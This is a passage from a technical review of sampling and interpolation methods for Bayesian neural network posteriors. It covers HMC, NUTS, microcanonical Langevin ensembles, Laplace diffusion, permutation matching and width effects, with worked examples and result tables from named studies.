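The total energy is $-f(w) + \tfrac12\lVert r\rVert^2$. Exact motion would conserve it, so the sampler would accept every proposal. The third step corrects the error that finite step sizes introduce. For example, take a single weight with $f(w) = -w^2/2$. Starting from $w = 1$ and $r = 1$, a leapfrog step of size 0.5 gives $w = 1.375$ and $r = 0.406$. The energy rises from 1 to 1.028, so the sampler accepts the move with probability 0.97.

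When HMC samples a curved valley, the gradient pushes its simulated particle back from the steep sides, while momentum carries the particle along the floor. HMC also moves freely in directions that leave the network's function unchanged, because the likelihood is constant there and only the prior pulls the weights back. It therefore uses some of its computation to sample different weights that give the same function.

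HMC needs a suitable step size and number of steps. The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), which Hoffman and Gelman published in 2014, sets both automatically. It repeatedly doubles the path's length, extending it forwards or backwards in time, until the two ends $w^-$ and $w^+$ start to approach each other. This happens when $(w^+ - w^-)\cdot r$ is negative for the momentum $r$ at either end. NUTS then selects one point on the path as the next sample. During a warm-up phase, it adjusts the step size to reach a target acceptance rate.

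### Long chains on an image classifier

Izmailov and colleagues set the path length to $\pi\alpha/2$, where $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the prior. In a spherical Gaussian with this standard deviation, a path of this length is a quarter turn, which swaps position and momentum and so produces an independent sample. This choice assumes that the posterior is about as wide as the prior, and for most individual weights it was. With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of $10^{-5}$, each sample took 70,248 leapfrog steps, each with a gradient over the whole training set. Computing one sample took about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips.

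The network was a ResNet-20 with smooth activations, trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. Izmailov and colleagues left out batch normalization because it makes the prediction for one image depend on others, and they did not randomly alter the training images because that would leave the likelihood without a clear meaning. The accuracies are therefore lower than usual for this dataset. The table compares HMC with a deep ensemble of 50 networks and with stochastic gradient HMC (SGHMC), which computes gradients on small batches and omits the acceptance step. Agreement is the share of test images on which a method's top prediction matches that of HMC. For HMC itself, agreement is between one chain and the other two.

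| Method | Passes through the training data | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain | 20 million | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% |
| SGHMC, cyclical learning rate | 10,000 | 89.6% | 92.7% | 76.4% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 25,000 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% |
| One ordinary network | 500 | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% |

A single HMC chain was thus more accurate than 50 separately trained networks. The networks sampled within a chain also varied widely. For some test images, they switched between giving the true label a probability near one and near zero. Dividing a fixed amount of computation among two or three chains was only slightly better than running one.

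Izmailov and colleagues concluded that the posterior contains connected regions whose weights represent varied functions. They plotted the posterior density on a plane through three samples from the same chain, taken 50 iterations apart, and the samples appeared to lie in three isolated modes. A chain is extremely unlikely to jump between truly isolated modes, so this one must have moved between them through directions outside the plane. This result is stronger than the earlier findings of mode connectivity because the sampler moved through the region without anyone first training a path.

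The evidence does not show that the whole posterior is one region. Some weights had very different distributions in different chains, and no test can rule out a large region that every chain missed.

In a test on film reviews, the sampled posterior needed no tempering, as $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood of all the temperatures tried. This supports the parameter-counting explanation for the temperatures of 5,000 and more in the low-dimensional slices, since sampling the full space omits no directions that tempering would have to compensate for. HMC also matched or beat subspace inference in log-likelihood on five small regression datasets.

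On corrupted images, however, the HMC average did worse than the deep ensemble and about as well as a single ordinary network. A likely reason is that the training data leave some directions in weight space undetermined. For example, if a pixel is black in every training image, the first-layer weights attached to it have no effect on the training loss. Weight decay shrinks these weights towards zero in ordinary training, while a correct posterior leaves them distributed as in the prior. When a corruption brightens that pixel, the weights add random noise to the prediction. Sampling a low-loss region more faithfully can therefore worsen predictions on shifted data.

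### Separate modes in the first layer

Smaller networks are harder to sample in some respects. In *Connecting the Dots*, Sommer and colleagues ran up to 12 NUTS chains on six regression datasets, using fully connected networks of various sizes and usually drawing 8,000 samples per chain after 10,000 warm-up steps. Their minimum standard was a linear model, which HMC with fixed settings beat in only 1% of experiments, so the automatic tuning in NUTS mattered a great deal.

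Averaging the samples worked well for networks with bounded tanh activations and two hidden layers of 16 neurons. On the airfoil data, the root mean squared error was 0.250 for one random sample, 0.182 for the average over all samples, and 0.239 for a deep ensemble of 12. The sample averages exclude every chain that did worse than the linear model, which somewhat favours sampling.

To see where the chains went, Sommer and colleagues plotted pairs of weights from ten chains in a network with seven layers. In the first layer, each chain stayed in its own tight cluster. In the middle layers, the clusters spread out and overlapped, and in the output layer they became tight again. They suggest that the inputs fix the role of each first-layer neuron, while neurons in the middle can take on many roles as long as the output stays right. (Overlap in a plot of two weights is only a hint of connectedness,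 because two sets can overlap in every such plot and still be separate in the full space.)

If only the first layer keeps the chains apart, far fewer chains than permuted copies should be enough. The results with 12 chains support this. LPPD improved with both more chains and more samples per chain, and prediction intervals that had been too narrow came close to their stated coverage.

In ReLU networks, however, many chains got stuck almost immediately near their starting points. With three hidden layers of 32 neurons, no ReLU chain beat the linear model on at least two of the four datasets tested. Tanh chains also became less reliable in this larger network, and only about a third of them succeeded on the same datasets.

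One cause is the scale of the prior. If every weight has variance one, a ReLU layer of 32 neurons multiplies the variance of the signal by about 16. Three such layers multiply it by about 4,000, so a starting point drawn from the prior makes very wrong predictions. Another cause is that a ReLU neuron outputs zero for negative inputs, so a neuron that is inactive on all the training data has no likelihood gradient to reactivate it.

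### Starting from a deep ensemble

Sommer and colleagues solved the problem by training several networks in the usual way and starting one chain from each. This changes where the chains start but not the prior or the posterior. Without any sampling steps, the trained networks would form an ordinary deep ensemble.

The table gives the LPPD on test data for ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 16 neurons.

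| Dataset | Deep ensemble | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Bike sharing | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Concrete | −0.08 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Energy | 1.93 | 1.91 | 1.94 | 2.06 |
| Protein | −1.05 | −0.78 | −0.77 | −0.75 |
| Yacht | 2.55 | 2.97 | 3.00 | 3.08 |

No chain got stuck, and a warm-up of 100 steps was enough, compared with 10,000 for the best chains with random starts. On most datasets, the first ten samples provided most of the improvement. On the energy data, however, the gains were smaller than the variation between data splits.

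On the concrete data, the root mean squared error shows a weakness that the LPPD does not. The error was 0.32 for the deep ensemble, 0.40 with 10 samples, 0.70 with 100 and 0.31 with 1,000. The standard deviation at 100 samples was 0.71, larger than the mean, so the predictions must have been very bad on at least one split. A few extreme networks probably caused this. One network with a huge error can ruin an averaged prediction, but it hardly affects the LPPD, which averages densities. If one network in 100 assigns zero density to the true values, the LPPD falls by only 0.01. A warm-up of 100 steps may have been too short, and anyone who needs a single predicted value should check for such outliers.

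The benefit of sampling around each solution should also depend on how tightly the data constrain the weights. Rügamer showed that in a one-layer ReLU network with no spare neurons and unlimited data, the posterior shrinks to the permuted copies of one solution. It then has the same form as the limiting distribution of a deep ensemble, so sampling around each solution gives no further benefit.

### Why convergence tests mislead

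The usual test of convergence is $\hat R$, which Dold and colleagues also used for the tunnel. For $K$ chains of $S$ samples each, let $W$ be the average variance within a chain and $B$ be $S$ times the variance of the chain means. Then

$$\hat R = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{S-1}{S}\,W + \frac{1}{S}\,B}{W}}.$$

Statisticians traditionally accept values of $\hat R$ up to 1.1, though stricter recent advice is to accept them only up to 1.01. The test assumes that every chain should give the same value for each weight, which is false for a neural network. Suppose two chains sample permuted copies of the same network, so that one weight averages 2 in the first chain and −1 in the second. If that weight's standard deviation within each chain is 0.1, $\hat R$ is about 21, even though the chains make identical predictions.

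The opposite error is also possible. If the standard deviation within each chain is 5, the same gap between the means gives an $\hat R$ of 1.09, which is below the traditional limit. Sommer and colleagues found large within-chain variances in the deeper layers. Averaging $\hat R$ over the whole network can therefore make the chains appear to have converged while those in the first layer remain far apart.

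Computing $\hat R$ from predictions removes the problem of permuted copies. Izmailov and colleagues did this for their image classifier and found values below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities. But a low value doesn't guarantee that the chains predict the same label. Suppose that in a two-class problem each sampled network gives a label a probability near zero or near one, and that the label's average probability is 0.45 in one chain and 0.55 in another. By the formula above, $\hat R$ is about 1.01, yet the two chains predict different labels. This may help to explain why the values were so low even though a chain still disagreed with the other two on 6% of test images.

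A high $\hat R$ between chains is not necessarily bad either. Sommer and colleagues found well-calibrated averages whose chains had clearly settled on different functions, and they argue that a test should not penalise this. They instead split each chain into four parts and compute $\hat R$ between those parts, layer by layer. Values near or below 1.1 were associated with good predictions. They also track each chain's LPPD as samples accumulate. Both checks show whether a chain has settled in its own region, but not whether the chains together have missed an important one.

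### Constant speed and a fixed budget

NUTS is slow even with good starting points, because a single sample can take hundreds of gradients. In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, Sommer and colleagues replaced it with a sampler that moves through weight space at constant speed. Its velocity $u$ is a vector of length one, and the weights follow

$$dw = u\,dt, \qquad du = (I - uu^\top)\left(\frac{\nabla \log p(w \mid D)}{d-1}\,dt + \eta\, dB\right),$$

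where $d$ is the number of weights, $B$ is random noise and $\eta$ sets its strength. The factor $I - uu^\top$ removes whatever part of the push lies along the direction of travel, so the gradient can turn the particle but never speed it up or slow it down. For example, if there are two weights, the velocity is $(1, 0)$ and the gradient is $(3, 4)$, only $(0, 4)$ acts. The noise gradually changes the direction so that the particle reaches new areas. Function-preserving directions get no special treatment, and the sampler moves along them as freely as HMC does.

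The samples follow the posterior in the limit of small steps, but finite steps introduce some bias, which HMC would remove with its acceptance step. Sommer and colleagues omit that step because the energy error grows with the number of weights, so keeping the acceptance rate constant would require smaller steps for larger networks. They instead control the bias by adjusting the step size until the energy error per weight stays below a set level.

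Each chain starts from an ordinarily trained network and takes 50,000 steps of warm-up and tuning, then 10,000 steps of sampling, from which the method keeps 100 or 1,000 networks. Each step uses two gradients, so a chain always uses 120,000. NUTS, with its default limit of 1,024 gradients per sample, often needed more than a million gradients for 1,000 samples. The next table gives results for ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 16 neurons, averaged over three splits of the data. Sampling times exclude the time needed to train the ensemble.

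| Dataset | LPPD, deep ensemble | LPPD, NUTS | LPPD, constant speed | Minutes, ensemble | Minutes, NUTS | Minutes, constant speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Bike sharing | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 5.7 | 48.3 | 5.4 |
| Concrete | −0.07 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Energy | 1.23 | 2.07 | 2.30 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Protein | −1.02 | −0.76 | −0.75 | 12.4 | 152.9 | 19.5 |
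| Yacht | 1.62 | 2.67 | 2.86 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

On the two largest datasets, sampling took about as long as training the ensemble or somewhat longer, and was eight to nine times as fast as NUTS. It scored at least as well as NUTS on every dataset, although the differences in LPPD were small on most of them.

The speed made it possible to sample larger networks. On Fashion-MNIST, a convolutional network with 61,706 weights had an LPPD of −0.227 as a deep ensemble and −0.216 with sampling. A single chain averaged −0.225, matching the whole deep ensemble. For a network with 7,452 weights on the same data, a single chain averaged −0.684, well below the ensemble's −0.486, and sampling from several starts reached −0.430. Single chains may have done better in the larger network because it offers more variety around one solution, but the two networks also differed in design. For a small attention-based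 text classifier trained from scratch, sampling did not improve on the ensemble.

Each gradient is still computed on the whole training set. In the experiments, running time grew roughly with the square of the number of examples, which Sommer and colleagues attribute to memory limits. Their 2026 follow-up, *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, develops versions that use small batches.

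### Avoiding changes that leave the outputs alone

*Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani et al., 2024) studies what goes wrong when a method ignores the shape of the sets of weights that compute the same function. Take the network $w_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 x)$ at the weights $(1, 1)$. All positive weights with $w_1 w_2 = 1$ compute the same function, and they form a curve whose tangent at $(1, 1)$ is $(1, -1)$. The data do not limit movement along the curve, so a Laplace approximation is as wide as the prior in the tangent direction. But it samples along the straight tangent line, where the function changes. At $(1.5, 0.5)$ the product has dropped to 0.75, and at $(2, 0)$ the output is zero everywhere. Many samples therefore fail to fit the training data.

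This also explains the earlier result that replacing the network with its linear approximation at the solution improves the predictions of a Laplace approximation, even though linearizing adds another source of error. In the linear version, a step along $(1, -1)$ does leave the training outputs unchanged.

Roy and colleagues use a random walk that keeps the original network and adapts to the curve. They measure the distance between two nearby weight settings by how much the outputs on the training data differ:

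$$\sum_{n} \lVert f_{w+\delta}(x_n) - f_w(x_n)\rVert^2 \approx \delta^\top G(w)\,\delta, \qquad G(w) = J(w)^\top J(w),$$

where $J(w)$ is the matrix of output gradients. (For classifiers, $G$ also includes the curvature of the loss.) Each step is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sqrt{2h}\;G(w_t)^{-1/2}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

with step size $h$. The inverse applies only to directions in which $G$ is not zero, and the walk does not move in the others. In the example, with a positive training input, the walk moves along $(1, 1)$ at the weights $(1, 1)$. At $(2, 0.5)$, which compute the same function, it moves along $(1, 4)$. Taking a single large step instead of many small ones gives the linearised Laplace approximation. The formula leaves out a correction for the changing geometry, which would take too much computation.

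This version, called Laplace diffusion, avoids function-preserving directions. It also avoids the possibly more numerous directions that keep the training outputs fixed but change the output elsewhere. A second version, kernel diffusion, instead moves only in directions where $G$ is zero. Its samples agree exactly on the training data, so it represents uncertainty only on new inputs.

Roy and colleagues tested Laplace diffusion on a LeNet with 44,000 weights and a ResNet with 270,000:

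| Method | MNIST accuracy | MNIST NLL | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace approximation | 14.6% | 3.81 | 71.7% | 1.00 |
| Linearised Laplace | 92.6% | 0.31 | 86.3% | 0.61 |
| Laplace diffusion | 98.7% | 0.04 | 90.5% | 0.35 |

The diffusion was also much better at detecting images from other datasets for the MNIST network, and slightly better for the CIFAR-10 network. The paper's NLL of 0.001 for the diffusion on Fashion-MNIST cannot be right, given the reported accuracy of 90.6%. Every misclassified image has a probability of at most one half for its true label, so the NLL must be at least $0.094 \times \ln 2 \approx 0.065$.

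The computation scales with network size as it does for a standard Laplace approximation, but it is larger by a constant factor because $G$ changes at every step. Common shortcuts, such as keeping only the diagonal of $G$, would remove the property that makes the method work.

### Drifting and refining

Reichlin, Vasco and Kragic (2025), in *Walking on the Fiber*, explore the region around one solution with nothing more than random pushes and ordinary training steps. They start $N$ copies of a trained network and give each a random direction $d_i$ of length one, which it keeps throughout. Each copy then repeats two operations $T$ times:

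$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\, d_i, \qquad \text{then } M \text{ times}\quad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w).$$

The push moves the network away from the solution, and the gradient steps bring it back to low loss. The small regression problem uses $N = 10$, $T = 100$, $M = 10$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.001$. These settings produce 1,000 networks in 10,000 gradient steps, a fifth of the steps used to train the original network.

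With those settings, the method limits movement in steep directions much more than in flat ones. Where the curvature is 100, each round of refinement removes 65% of the displacement, so the displacement levels off at about half of one push. Where the curvature is 0.01, refinement removes almost none of it, and 100 pushes add up. The network therefore moves along flat directions whether or not they preserve the function, and the method does not correct for those that do.

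Each copy keeps moving outwards, so the spread of these networks depends on the size and number of pushes, and they are not strictly samples from the posterior. To generate new networks quickly, Reichlin and colleagues train an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses weight settings into a short code and reconstructs them. In the space of codes, the paths should be nearly straight. The method picks a path at random, picks a point uniformly between its start and end, and decodes that point into weights. This distribution is flat along each path, much as ESPRO's is over its simplexes.

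The autoencoder's size becomes a problem as networks grow. With hidden layers of 256 units, as in the regression problem, it needs about 512 parameters for every weight in the original network. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Reichlin and colleagues applied the method only to the last two layers.

The results were mixed. On MNIST the method had an NLL of 0.12, compared with 0.17 for a deep ensemble and 0.15 for ESPRO. On Fashion-MNIST its NLL was 0.58, higher than the ensemble's 0.47. On six small classification datasets, it had the lowest NLL or tied for it on three, but on one of the others its calibration error was 27%, against 8% for the ensemble. Its largest apparent success, an NLL of 0.70 on CIFAR-10 against 1.55 for the ensemble, is weak evidence for the method because the ensemble was so poor. A deep ensemble in another 2026 study had an NLL of 0.30 on the same dataset. HMC also did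 worse than the ensemble on all six small datasets, contrary to the HMC results above, which suggests poor tuning.

The same tests are one of the few independent comparisons of ESPRO with deep ensembles. ESPRO had the higher NLL on five of the six small datasets, though the difference was usually smaller than the variation between runs.

### Reusing the optimiser's statistics

The other study is Schlager, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Posterior Exploration with Optimizer-Derived Geometry*. They noticed that the usual way of starting chains from trained networks throws away useful information. AdamW, a standard optimiser, keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient,

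$$\nu_t = \beta\,\nu_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,g_{t-1}^2,$$

which is large for weights on which the loss depends steeply. Schlager and colleagues use the final values to set a mass for each weight, $M = \mathrm{diag}(\sqrt{\nu} + \varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. They then run SGHMC, which in its standard form repeats

$$w \leftarrow w + h\,M^{-1} r, \qquad r \leftarrow r - h\,\nabla \tilde U(w) - h\,C M^{-1} r + \sqrt{2hC}\;\epsilon,$$

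where $\tilde U$ is the negative log posterior estimated from a small batch and $C$ is a friction constant. Heavy weights move slowly and light ones quickly. If $M$ were the full matrix of curvatures, a bowl-shaped posterior would look perfectly round to the sampler. The square root goes only part of the way. Where two curvatures differ by a factor of 10,000, a factor of 100 remains.

The masses also partly correct for rescaling. Suppose a neuron's incoming weights grow by a factor of four and its outgoing weights shrink by the same factor. The gradients and masses for the incoming weights then fall to a quarter, so these weights typically move twice as fast. A full correction would make them move four times as fast. But in the main experiments, Schlager and colleagues averaged the masses within each layer to keep the sampler stable. This removes most of the correction between neurons in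 the same layer, though the sampler still moves along directions that leave the network's function unchanged.

AdamW already computes the statistics, so the method adds almost no computation, and it worked without warm-up. The tests covered two regression datasets, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a small language model trained on Shakespeare. On CIFAR-10, the LPPD was −0.305 for the deep ensemble, −0.264 for SGHMC with equal masses, −0.262 with masses from $\nu$ and −0.258 with masses from the last squared gradient alone. Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 therefore came from sampling itself. Unequal masses helped more on the protein data, where LPPD rose from −0.717 to −0.643 with equal masses and to −0.600 with masses from $\nu$. On Shakespeare, equal masses gave the best perplexity. Unequal masses also made the results less sensitive to the step size.

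A version of SGHMC that keeps adapting its masses during a warm-up did worse on most tasks than the version with fixed masses, with an LPPD of −0.294 on CIFAR-10. Schlager and colleagues found that adaptation made the masses very similar across chains, whereas fixed masses preserved the differences between the solutions where the chains started. They suggest that the adaptive chains lost some of the variety that makes an ensemble useful.

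## Interpolating between whole posteriors: permutations, width and sampling noise

Separately trained networks are far apart in weight space partly because their hidden neurons are in different orders. Reordering the neurons doesn't change a network's predictions or, under the usual Gaussian prior, its posterior density, so a Bayesian average needs only one ordering of each network. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) illustrates this duplication by plotting the output weights from 10,000 checkpoints of perceptrons with two hidden neurons, where the main mode appears twice. If suitable orderings brought all solutions into one region with no loss barriers on the straight lines between them, a sampler could explore that region and ignore its copies.

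### Matching the neurons of two networks

The earlier network with outputs $y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ shows why the order of neurons matters. Halfway between this network and its swapped copy, both neurons have incoming and outgoing weights of $(0.5, 0.5)$. Both outputs are then $0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, so the midpoint network gives the same outputs for the inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$.

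The neurons of a separately trained network may still have close counterparts in another network, even though it is not an exact copy. Suppose network $A$ has the weights above, with incoming weights $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and the same outgoing weights. Network $B$ has incoming weights $(0.1, 0.9)$ and $(1.1, 0.2)$ and outgoing weights $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$. Weight matching searches for the order of $B$'s neurons that brings its weights closest to $A$'s. Reordering does not change the length of $B$'s weight vector, so the closest order is the one that gives the largest dot product with $A$'s weight vector. The table gives the dot product for each pair of neurons, using both incoming and outgoing weights.

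| | $B$'s first neuron | $B$'s second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| $A$'s first neuron | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| $A$'s second neuron | 1.9 | 0.2 |

Keeping the order gives a total of 0.3 and swapping gives 4.0, so the method swaps $B$'s neurons. The new midpoint has incoming weights $(1.05, 0.1)$ and $(0.05, 0.95)$ and computes nearly the same function as $A$ and $B$.

With one hidden layer, finding the best order of the units is a standard assignment problem that computers solve quickly. With more hidden layers, reordering one layer also rearranges the weights of the next. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) proved that finding the best combination of orders is then NP-hard, so a fast exact method is unlikely to exist. Its approximate algorithm reorders one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, until nothing improves. The algorithm takes from a few seconds to a few minutes and uses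 no training data.

### Do all solutions share one region?

In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (2021), Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues conjectured that in wide enough networks, reordering the hidden units can remove the loss barriers on the straight lines between most SGD solutions. Trying every order is impossible for all but tiny networks, so they compared separately trained networks with randomly reordered copies of a single network, for which a barrier-free order certainly exists. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, the two groups had very similar barriers, both before and after a search for better orders.

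This evidence is indirect. For VGG and ResNet architectures, the search could not lower the barrier even between copies of the same network, so its failure on separately trained networks is uninformative. Entezari and colleagues also proved a version of the conjecture for one hidden layer of $h$ neurons with random, untrained weights. Their error bound shrinks roughly as $h^{-1/(2d+4)}$ for $d$ inputs, so halving it for 784-pixel MNIST images requires $2^{1572}$ times as many neurons.

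Ainsworth and colleagues provided more direct evidence with a matching method that removed the barrier between fully connected networks on MNIST and between very wide ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10. The barrier remained for ResNet-20 networks of ordinary width, and matching lowered the barrier on ImageNet by 67%. A VGG-16 has about $10^{35160}$ possible orders of its hidden units, so the remaining barriers could exist because the search missed a better order. But Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed solutions that no reordering can connect by a straight low-loss line. SGD does not normally find these solutions, so whether the conjecture holds depends on how the networks were trained.

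Connecting pairs of solutions also doesn't establish that they all share a common region. If $B$ and $C$ each match $A$, the line from $B$ to $C$ can still have a barrier. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes several versions of the claim. The formal conjecture requires a single order of $A$ that connects $A$ to every other solution in the set, with those solutions left in their original order. The paper shows that any two of them would then already be joined by a low-loss path that bends once, at the reordered $A$.

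### A star with one central network

Sonthalia, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?*, conjectured a weaker property for narrower networks, that after matching, one central network connects to every SGD solution by a straight low-loss line. A star domain is a set with a central point whose straight lines to all other points stay inside the set. Lines between the other points may leave it, like a line between two tips of a drawn star.

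To find such a centre $\theta$, they trained up to 50 ordinary solutions and then repeated two operations:

1. At the start of each epoch, reorder the neurons of every solution $\theta_n$ to match $\theta$.
2. For each batch, pick a solution and a position $t$ at random, compute the loss at $(1-t)\theta + t\theta_n$, and move $\theta$ to lower it.

This resembles training the bend of a connecting chain, except that all pairs of solutions share the same bend. On CIFAR-10, the centre had almost no barrier with the 50 solutions used to train it. It matters more whether the centre also connects to solutions not used to train it. The table compares these barriers with those between two ordinary solutions, all after matching.

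| Network and data | Training loss, ordinary solution | Training loss, centre | Barrier, two ordinary solutions | Barrier, centre to new solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.383 | 0.078 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.059 | 1.281 | 0.336 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 2.905 | 0.756 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.006 | 0.635 | 6.920 | 3.735 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.711 | 1.380 | 5.948 | 2.794 |

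The centre is better connected than an ordinary solution, but most of its barriers are far from zero. Even the lowest barrier, 0.078 per image, reduces the posterior density by a factor of about $e^{3900}$. For DenseNet and ImageNet, the centre has a much higher loss than an ordinary solution. Training the centre with more solutions kept lowering the barrier up to the limit of 50, so using more than 50 might produce a better centre.

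Sonthalia and colleagues also averaged predictions over networks drawn from the lines of the star. On CIFAR-10, the resulting confidence ranked predictions better than a deep ensemble's, but the expected calibration error was higher. Training the star took about 31 hours in total, with about half an hour for each of its 50 solutions and six hours for its centre. The largest ensemble in the comparison had 19 networks and took less than ten hours.

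### Width without matching

Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that sufficiently wide networks can be connected without matching. They averaged the weights of two VGG-11 networks at 16 times the usual width and of two ResNet-20 networks at 32 times the usual width. On CIFAR-10, the midpoint networks lost only 1.3 and 2.7 percentage points of accuracy. After temperature scaling, the loss barriers were 0.066 and 0.087. With matching they were 0.177 and 0.173, although the ResNet results varied a lot between pairs.

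For example, suppose $A$ and $B$ each have two hidden neurons, but $A$ uses only the first and $B$ only the second. As with neuron splitting, averaging the weights leaves each neuron with a quarter of its original output. The midpoint network therefore computes $(f_A + f_B)/4$, half the average of the two outputs. It ranks the classes in the same order as the average of the two networks' logits, but with less confidence.

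Ito and colleagues showed that the same happens in a deeper ReLU network without biases if two conditions hold. Each network's weights must send the other's hidden signals to zero, and the ReLU must act on a mixture of the two signals as if it were linear. At position $t$ between the networks, the output of layer $\ell$ is then

$$f_\ell = (1-t)^\ell f_\ell^A + t^\ell f_\ell^B.$$

With four layers of weights, the midpoint's logits are one eighth of the average of the two networks' logits, and temperature scaling with $T = 1/8$ restores their size. In the experiments, both conditions held more closely as width grew, because each trained network relied strongly on a smaller share of its neurons, and the two networks' shares overlapped less.

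Matching helps interpolation by making two networks similar, while width helps when their weights are nearly orthogonal. In the second case, the straight line between them passes through networks that combine two different functions, as the middle of Kuditipudi and colleagues' path does. In very wide networks, even randomly reordering the units made little difference.

Width alone was not enough to make the barriers small. Most of the experiments used a weight decay of 0.003, and with 0.0001 the barriers for VGG-11 and ResNet-20 remained large. An appendix states the opposite, that weaker weight decay gives smaller barriers in wide networks. Entezari and colleagues used no weight decay, which may help explain why width did not lower the barriers in their VGG and ResNet networks. Ito and colleagues argue that weight decay keeps the weight matrices close to low rank, so each network responds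 to only a few directions.

### From single networks to posteriors

The midpoint of two networks is a single point, and its loss says nothing about the networks around it. Rossi, Singh and Hannagan (2023), in *On permutation symmetries in Bayesian neural network posteriors*, instead interpolated between whole distributions. They ran variational inference from two random starts, approximating the posterior each time by an independent Gaussian for every weight. This is a mean-field approximation, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each weight. The distribution at position $t$ has

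$$\mu_t = (1-t)\mu_A + t\mu_B, \qquad \sigma_t = (1-t)\sigma_A + t\sigma_B.$$

For example, a weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in one posterior, and mean 4 and standard deviation 3 in the other, has mean 2 and standard deviation 2 at the midpoint. This path is the Wasserstein geodesic, which moves the probability through weight space with the least total squared displacement. Mixing samples from the two posteriors would show no barrier, but only because it never evaluates the weights between them.

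At each of 25 positions, Rossi and colleagues sampled 128 networks, averaged their predictions and measured the loss. The barrier therefore belongs to the Bayesian average. They also extended weight matching to distributions by choosing the reordering $P$ that minimises

$$\lVert \mu_A - P\mu_B \rVert^2 + \lVert \sigma_A - P\sigma_B \rVert^2,$$

so that paired neurons have similar uncertainties as well as similar mean weights.

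Without matching, performance dropped sharply between the two posteriors. Matching removed the barrier for fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and nearly removed it for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Matching failed on CIFAR-100, possibly because the algorithm did not find a suitable order. Rossi and colleagues conjectured that all variational solutions are linearly connected after matching, but their evidence covers only Gaussians fitted around single solutions, not the full posterior.

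For ResNet-20, greater width lowered the barrier of the Bayesian average only after matching, which seems to conflict with Ito and colleagues' finding that width can replace matching. Ryum and Kang (2026), in *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*, resolved the conflict by testing both the single network whose weights are the means $\mu_t$ and the Bayesian average over samples around it on the same unmatched paths. They trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 at 1, 8, 16 and 32 times the usual width, with three pairs of posteriors per width, and fitted a separate temperature for each predictor at every position on the path.

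As width grew, the barrier for the mean network fell, but the barrier for the Bayesian average stayed large. At 32 times the usual width, the two predictors were almost equally accurate at the ends of the path, but at the midpoint the Bayesian average was less than half as accurate as the mean network. The straight line between the means therefore has low loss, but typical samples around its midpoint predict badly.

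### Why sampling noise grows relative to the signal

The explanation concerns what happens inside each layer. Let $M$ be a layer's mean weight matrix and $h$ its input. A sampled network uses $M + \varepsilon$, so its output is the signal $Mh$ plus the noise $\varepsilon h$. If every weight has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the layer has $m$ outputs, the expected squared length of the noise is $m\sigma^2\lVert h\rVert^2$. Relative to the signal, it is

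$$\frac{m\sigma^2\lVert h\rVert^2}{\lVert Mh\rVert^2} = \frac{m\sigma^2}{g}, \qquad g = \frac{\lVert Mh\rVert^2}{\lVert h\rVert^2},$$

where $g$ is the layer's gain. If $\sigma$ stays the same and the gain falls, the noise becomes larger relative to the signal.

In the ideal case described by Ito and colleagues, the midpoint input is proportional to $h_A + h_B$, and each network's weights ignore the other's input, so $M_A h_B = M_B h_A = 0$. Leaving out the constant of proportionality, which cancels in the gain, the midpoint signal is

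$$\tfrac12(M_A + M_B)(h_A + h_B) = \tfrac12(M_A h_A + M_B h_B).$$

Suppose the two inputs are orthogonal and equally long, and so are the two signals. The squared length of the midpoint signal is then half that of either network's own signal, while the squared length of the input is twice as large. The gain is therefore a quarter of its value at the ends. The table gives an example for a layer with two inputs, two outputs and $\sigma = 0.5$.

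| | Network $A$ | Network $B$ | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Diagonal of the mean weight matrix | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Signal | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Gain | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Squared noise relative to squared signal | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

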